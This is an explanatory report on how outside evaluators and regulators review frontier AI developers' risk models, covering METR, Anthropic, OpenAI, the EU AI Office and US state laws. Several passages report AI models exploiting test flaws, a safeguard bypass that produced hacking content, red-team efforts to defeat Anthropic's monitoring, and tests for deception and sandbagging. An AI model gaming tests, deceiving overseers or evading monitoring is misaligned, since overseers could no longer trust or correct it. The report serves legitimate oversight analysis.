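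This makes METR's spring objection look more important. METR had objected that Anthropic's argument ignored the possibility of AI speeding up research without fully automating it. The flaw did not change METR's conclusion about Opus 4.6, but by November METR thought such a speed-up was happening. A reader who had looked only at the "agree" in the spring review would have missed the warning. The spring verdict may still have been right, since METR thought AI's contribution had grown over time and faster progress is not in itself a catastrophe.

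METR also compared the public version of the August risk report with a private version and other confidential data. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes METR's finding that the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring". Only a reviewer with inside evidence could have found this. But Anthropic's redactions kept METR from publishing its more detailed estimates. thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes METR's statement that the redactions covered some of the findings that most informed its conclusions about risk.

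Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, replied in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but thought that revealing what was driving the acceleration would help others go faster. He also promised that within weeks Anthropic would publish its own analysis of its rate of progress.

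### Knowledge and stake

METR takes no payment for this work, so it has no direct financial interest in a verdict, but it does depend on developers in other ways. METR's *Featured Research* states that companies including Anthropic and OpenAI have provided access and tokens (credits for running their AI systems), which METR also uses for research and engineering. A harsh review could put this support at risk.

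METR also has an interest in its own methods. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* proposes a way for developers to work with METR on producing and publishing evidence. In the Opus 4.6 review, METR recommended that Anthropic have people try to defeat its monitoring and other checks. Two weeks after the review came out, METR published its own exercise of this kind on Anthropic's monitoring systems. The recommendation may have been excellent, and METR's experience probably improved it, but an organization that offers a type of test is likely to notice when a developer's risk model lacks it.

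The conflict is greater when the reviewer is preparing a rival assessment. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assesses the risk from AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Its assessment window ran from 16 February to 16 March, so METR was assessing risks at Anthropic while it reviewed Anthropic's account of closely related risks. METR could use what it learned from one job in the other. But if its own assessment had reached a very different conclusion, it would have been judging a competitor's work.

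Wanting to keep its access would make METR lenient towards developers, while wanting to promote its own methods would make it harsh about theirs. It is unclear from METR's record which interest is stronger. It agreed with Anthropic's main conclusion in all three reviews up to May but objected to much of the reasoning, and in November it criticised the public risk report on a sensitive subject.

How much anyone can infer from this record depends partly on the terms of publication, because a favourable review is better evidence when the reviewer was free to publish an unfavourable one. During both 2026 reviews of Anthropic's reports, the company could have vetoed publication altogether, but METR could tell people that a review was under way, which would have made a veto hard to hide. METR (2026) needed approval from OpenAI's communications and legal team to publish its June evaluation of GPT-5.6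 Sol. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that Anthropic's terms changed in October, and that six METR staff embedded at the company may now publish their assessments without prior approval, subject to limited redactions.

How strong the reviewer's own evidence has to be depends on the probability the decision-maker requires. In the invented example, the developer's evidence brought the odds that the risk is below the limit to 8 to 1. A probability of 95 per cent means odds of 19 to 1, so the reviewer's test results need to be only about 2.4 times as likely if the risk is below the limit as if it is above. For 99 per cent, they need to be about 12 times as likely. If the reviewer believes this ratio is 20 when it is really 5, it will put the probability above 99 per cent when the true figure is about 97.6. This overconfidence makes no difference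 to a decision-maker who requires 95 per cent, but it misleads one who requires 99.

The figure will also be too high if the reviewer's tests resemble the developer's, because the formula then counts some evidence twice. The reviewer is badly placed to correct either mistake, since it chose the tests. Someone else has to examine the tests, and critics of drug appraisals might ask for the same check on NICE's assessment groups.

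A body with its own evidence can therefore review a developer's risk model usefully if it states what it would have concluded without that evidence, as METR did in the spring of 2026. It should not decide how much weight its own evidence deserves. Once Anthropic publishes its promised analysis, Anthropic and METR will each have an account of how fast AI is accelerating Anthropic's research, so METR should not be the one to choose between them.

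## Who sees both risk models before an AI system is released

If METR should not choose between its own account of Anthropic's progress and Anthropic's account, someone else has to choose. None of the company policies, laws and pledges described below, which run to December 2026, requires joint or separate review of two risk models. Usually, the developer writes the main risk model, receives the outsiders' findings and decides whether to release the AI system. Europe is the main exception, because a regulator there can receive both accounts and has the power to act on them.

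### OpenAI's testers and its advisory group

According to OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), the company uses outsiders in three ways. Independent evaluators apply their own methods to an early version of an AI system. Methodology reviewers examine how OpenAI measures and interprets risk. Specialists in fields such as biology try the system on problems from their work and report how much it helped.

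Independent evaluators could develop their work into a second risk model, but they usually stop at a claim about a particular capability. Before OpenAI released GPT-5, outside groups tested how well it could work alone for long periods, plan laboratory work, deceive its overseers and attack computer networks. Some tested it both with and without safeguards. Several could read its written reasoning, which made deliberate underperformance easier to notice.

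OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) distinguishes an evaluation, a single test or measurement, from an assessment, a broader judgement about whether the evidence supports a conclusion about risk. Most of its advice concerns evaluations. It recommends that reports state which version of the system the evaluators tested, what tools and budget they used, and how they checked for cheating.

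Details like these can greatly change a result. For example, in METR's test of GPT-5.4, the system at first seemed able to complete tasks that take people about 13 hours. When METR excluded successes that exploited flaws in the tests, the estimate fell to about 6 hours. Two teams could therefore score the same runs and report figures that differ by about a factor of two.

At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of safety leaders, reviews both internal and outside evidence about a system's capabilities and safeguards. Under OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework, its policy on severe risks, the group then makes a recommendation to the company's leadership, which decides. The group may ask independent experts for their opinion of the evidence. It is the nearest thing OpenAI has to a joint panel, but its members work for the developer, and an outside opinion is only one part of what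 they consider.

### The gpt-oss review

In August 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss, an AI system whose weights anyone can download and retrain. OpenAI retrained it to be as dangerous as possible in biology and hacking, to find out whether a malicious group could raise it to the level the company's framework calls "High".

Few outsiders have the equipment or expertise to repeat such an experiment, so OpenAI asked outside reviewers to check its methods and results instead. OpenAI's gpt-oss model card lists them as METR, the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the computer scientist Daniel Kang. Over several weeks, OpenAI gave them records of test runs and details of the retraining, and collected 22 recommendations. It acted on 11, including 9 of the 12 that the reviewers had marked as most urgent. For example, it added a test of whether the system could find mistakes in laboratory procedures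 and updated a virology test.

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group concluded that even the retrained system did not reach the High level. So OpenAI wrote the risk assessment, chose which criticisms to accept and judged the result. But it published the changes it had made and gave reasons for rejecting other recommendations. Readers can at least see some of what the reviewers wanted and how OpenAI answered, which the finished assessment alone would not have shown.

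The reviewers had no estimate of their own to compare with OpenAI's. They could point out that a test was out of date, but without running the experiment they could not show that a system with better retraining would have crossed the threshold. A methodology review is a good substitute for a second risk model when only the developer can run the tests, but a weaker one when the dispute is about how many people would misuse the system, because outsiders can estimate that without the developer's computers.

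OpenAI's contracts also limit who can see an evaluator's work. In the excerpts that OpenAI published in 2025, an evaluator's results from an unreleased AI system count as OpenAI's confidential information, and the evaluator needs written approval to publish them. OpenAI says that it checks publications for confidentiality and accuracy, and that payment never depends on the result. An outside panel that wanted both risk models before a release would still need OpenAI's consent, unless the law compelled disclosure. One excerpt lifts confidentiality for everything except trade secrets after two years, which is long after the decision about release.

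### When Anthropic's policy calls for outside review

Under version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, the company publishes a risk report every three to six months. Its specialists draft the report, and other staff look for weaknesses in it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, then decide whether the assessment is adequate and how to proceed with development and release. They receive whatever outside feedback is available by then.

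The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust normally learn of the decision afterwards. They have to approve the report only when Anthropic's case for going ahead depends heavily on the argument that its AI systems add little to the risk other companies already create.

Outside review is compulsory only if a report covers a "highly capable" AI system and its public version is so heavily redacted that readers cannot judge its conclusions. The chief executive, the Responsible Scaling Officer, the board or the Trust can each decide that the redactions are that serious. A system counts as highly capable if it can replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if the pace of AI progress has doubled for reasons that plausibly include automated research. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an outside analysis of an earlier version of the policy, calls this a very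 high bar.

The second route to that threshold depends on a number that a developer and an evaluator could easily dispute. For example, the interval around METR's November estimate for Anthropic includes a doubling, though METR and the policy may measure the earlier pace differently. The policy leaves the conclusion to Anthropic, so if the company put the figure at 1.8 and an evaluator put it at 2.1, the rule would not require an outside review, even though the disagreement would be a strong reason for one.

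The Trust can order a review anyway. An April 2026 amendment to the policy gave it this power, and also let it approve the company's choice of reviewers (Anthropic, 2026). The Trust may request a public or private review of a whole risk report or of particular sections. The power covers Anthropic's own reports. If METR produces a separate risk model, the policy does not provide for anyone to review it or compare it with Anthropic's.

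The timetable makes it harder for a review to affect a release. Anthropic sends the report to outside reviewers within a week of giving it to the board and the Trust, and asks for public comments within 30 days of receipt. The comments could arrive 37 days after the board learned of a decision that the chief executive had already made. METR finished its third review 52 days after receiving the confidential supplement. Anthropic eventually wants reviewers to finish before the board and the Trust consider the report, and may later require this.

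Risk reports also follow their own schedule, so not every release comes with one. When Anthropic releases a system significantly more capable than those whose risks it has already analysed, it publishes a separate analysis, but outside review is explicitly required only for the regular reports. A system could be in public use for months before it appears in a report that outsiders review.

When a review takes place, the reviewer must assess whether the report contains enough information and sound reasoning, identify any key claims it disagrees with, and recommend ways to reduce the risk. It must also judge whether the redactions matter to those disagreements. A later joint panel could start from these findings. However, Anthropic does not promise to answer each point, so a disagreement can remain on the public record without changing anything.

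Anthropic may also divide a report among reviewers by expertise. For example, SecureBio might review the chapter on biological weapons while METR reviews the one on automated research. This is sensible because few people understand both subjects, but someone still has to add up the risks. If the estimates in two chapters are each 0.0006 harmful events a year, from different sources, each is below a limit of 0.001, but their total of 0.0012 is above it. An outside reviewer who read only one chapter could not know that the total exceeds the limit.

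### What government institutes give developers

The UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation test AI systems by agreement with developers. Neither licenses AI systems, so developers still decide whether to release them. From what is public, the two bodies mostly give developers test results and the methods behind them, not a full risk model.

OpenAI's playbook describes two such results from the UK institute. In simulated computer networks, raising AI systems' budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved their performance by up to 59 per cent, and performance was still rising at the highest budget. In another test, the institute's experts found a way around the safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 that produced harmful hacking content for every malicious request OpenAI had supplied.

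In the water-utility example, the first finding would help estimate the added chance of success, and the second would help estimate the safeguard failure rate. A developer could use both in its own risk model. But some attackers may not find a method that defeats every safeguard, even if one exists, and the tests do not indicate how many attackers will try. The institute might estimate more harm than the developer does from the same findings, and the developer would not learn this from the test results.

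Governments may be better placed than companies to supply the missing terms, because police and intelligence agencies know more about who is planning attacks. Governments may already combine this knowledge with their institutes' test results in private assessments for ministers. If so, a developer could still be using a much lower estimate of the number of attackers than the government's. In the public decision on a release, the institutes mainly supply facts.

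### The European rules

Developers can voluntarily follow the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI to show that they comply with the EU AI Act. Before putting one of the most capable AI systems on the market, developers who have signed the code's safety chapter send a report to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these systems. The report includes the developer's analysis of severe risks and the developer's reasons for considering them acceptable.

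The Code also requires signatories to "ensure that adequately qualified independent external evaluators conduct model evaluations" (quoted in Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026, *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*). A developer is exempt if, for instance, it has searched for qualified evaluators and could not find any. Developers include the evaluators' available reports in their submissions to the AI Office but do not have to endorse them.

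The AI Office can therefore read both accounts, which no other regulator discussed here is sure to be able to do. But the Code calls for tests from evaluators, not a risk model, and it does not require the developer or the AI Office to reconcile the two accounts term by term. Suppose the evaluator in the worked example reports only its figure of 0.01 for the added chance of success. That figure alone would push the developer's total over the limit, but the AI Office would discover this only by putting it into the developer's formula.

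In Europe, disagreement can lead to enforcement. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce the Act's rules for these systems through the AI Office. It can demand documents, test a system or appoint independent experts to test it, and require the developer to reduce a risk or withdraw the system. Fines can reach 3 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. But the developer does not need the AI Office's approval before release, so a dispute may still be unresolved when the public starts using the system.

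A scientific panel of independent experts advises the AI Office and can issue a formal alert when it suspects that an AI system poses a concrete risk across the EU. The alert can lead the Commission to investigate. The panel is independent enough for a joint review, and the AI Office could ask its members to compare an evaluator's findings with a developer's report, but the Act does not make this comparison a routine step before release.

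If the AI Office orders its own tests, it will have a third account to consider and, like METR, will be judging other people's work while having results of its own. The Act's provision for independent experts would let the Office bring in reviewers who had no part in the tests.

### Illinois, New York and the White House accord

Illinois's law SB 315, as Charnock and colleagues describe it, requires large developers to publish a framework that explains, among other things, how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks and the effectiveness of safeguards. They must also hire an independent auditor each year to check that they comply with these requirements.

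The auditor may well see both the developer's risk model and an evaluator's, but it is checking compliance and is not required to decide which estimate of harm is better. A developer that accurately described its use of evaluators and did what it described could pass, even if an evaluator's estimate was a hundred times the developer's. The disagreement would matter to the audit mainly if the developer had promised to respond to evaluators and then failed to.

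New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents to the state. These duties give officials the developer's account of its precautions. They don't require a developer to obtain a second risk model, so officials may not have two models to compare before a release. An incident report could show that a developer's risk estimate was too low, but only after the incident.

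In September 2026 six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes a pledge to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. OpenAI, quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, said the companies "agreed to independent assessments of our safety controls". Such an assessment would mostly concern the safeguard failure rate, so a company could keep the pledge without asking an outsider to estimate the whole risk.

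The Associated Press reported at the time that the accord was a form of self-policing, with internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. A board committee could receive both risk models and question the people who wrote them. The companies' descriptions do not specify whether it would have to do so, or what would happen if the two risk models conflicted. The accord is voluntary, so an evaluator that thinks a company has ignored its findings cannot use the accord to stop a release.

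### What embedded evaluators may publish

An embedded evaluator is an outsider who works inside a developer with nearly the same access as an employee. In September 2026 the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI both promised to admit such evaluators. Embedded evaluators can learn much more than ordinary testers, so the terms on which they can publish determine whether anyone outside the company ever sees an account of the risk other than the developer's own.

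The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* carries a Reuters report, based on unnamed sources, that on 5 October OpenAI and Anthropic were still seeking strict editorial control over evaluators' reports, to protect trade secrets. By 8 October, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators had progressed. OpenAI told Reuters that it was not seeking approval over the full text of reports. Anthropic said that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their conclusions and what they published, but that it kept the right to approve reports by new evaluators.

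CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes three levels of access that Anthropic has since set up. Evaluators at the lowest level carry out narrow investigations and need approval to publish. Those at the middle level get more information and can publish without approval. METR, at the highest level, has similar publication rights and access comparable to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors, but it cannot see customer data, legally privileged material or the design of the AI systems.

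OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The terms vary. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes Apollo Research's terms. Apollo Research studies whether AI systems deceive their developers. The table compares its terms with those of two evaluators at Anthropic.

| Evaluator | What it examines | Developer's control over publication |
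|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and company practices | Narrow redactions, which METR may question in public |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | One chapter of the August risk report | Approval needed |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether AI systems try to undermine controls | Redaction of confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable |

A redaction can remove the evidence for a conclusion but leave the conclusion in place. Apollo Research may then explain how the gap affects what readers can judge. Its paper *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats this freedom to describe the limits of its own work as essential. Without such an explanation, a panel could not tell whether an evaluator had found no problem or had found one it could not publish. The panel would still not have the missing evidence.

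Apollo also cannot publish information from conversations with OpenAI staff unless the company formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. For example, an engineer might mention that the safeguards failed 40 per cent of the time in an internal exercise, while the official risk model assumes 10 per cent. Apollo could publish the 40 per cent figure only if OpenAI confirmed it or Apollo's own tests produced it. If OpenAI declined to confirm it, Apollo could report the refusal and explain how it limited the conclusions. A decision-maker outside the company would then know that something was in dispute, but might not know that the two failure rates differed by a factor of four.

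Critics think the limits on conversations also make such discoveries less likely. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that only two of OpenAI's four assessors seemed free to talk to employees at all, and that none could read the company's internal messages. If an employee who isn't on an approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards for this work exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Mowshowitz welcomes the programme but argues it falls well short of the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised in September.

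The assessments also differ in what they could contribute to a comparison. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week study of OpenAI's tests for behaviour such as deception. The study will therefore produce a review of the tests' methodology. Apollo will examine four claims, including that training did not encourage AI systems to undermine controls and that the systems have not tried to do so during internal use. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) recommends that evaluators try to verify or falsify developers' safety claims.

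When an evaluator follows the developer's list of claims, disagreements are easy to locate because both sides address the same statements. But the evaluator may never examine a danger that the list omits. Apollo could reduce this problem by adding its own claims to the list.

### Where a serious concern can go

Publication does not oblige anyone to act. Charnock and colleagues examine whom an evaluator might alert if it finds a serious weakness: a senior employee responsible for safety, a body such as the company's board, or a government agency. In March 2026, a METR employee spent three weeks trying to defeat Anthropic's monitoring, and METR's public report on the exercise described no formal procedure for such alerts. Anthropic fixed some serious problems quickly, but METR would have had no agreed next step if the company had refused.

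A senior employee is the easiest person to reach, but may want to play down a finding that would delay a release or may be unable to overrule the people who want to go ahead. Charnock and colleagues therefore recommend that serious or unresolved concerns go on to an oversight body, such as the Long-Term Benefit Trust at Anthropic or the Safety and Security Committee at OpenAI. They also want the developer to publish which recommendations it will adopt and how, and to report on its progress.

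If the Trust received an evaluator's warning alongside Anthropic's risk report, it would be close to acting as a joint panel. Its members would need time and technical help to do it well. They could use their existing power to request a review and choose reviewers who had worked on neither the warning nor the report. The same approach might work at OpenAI. In both cases, the result would depend on whether the oversight body could make management wait for the comparison, since one that arrived after the release could only help with the next decision.

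Charnock and colleagues expect that evaluators should eventually be able to take the most serious unresolved concerns to a government body, in a largely unredacted report written for that purpose. The developer and the evaluator would agree beforehand on how serious a concern must be to report. For a dispute over a risk model, they could agree that any difference qualifies if it moves the expected harm across the decision-maker's limit.
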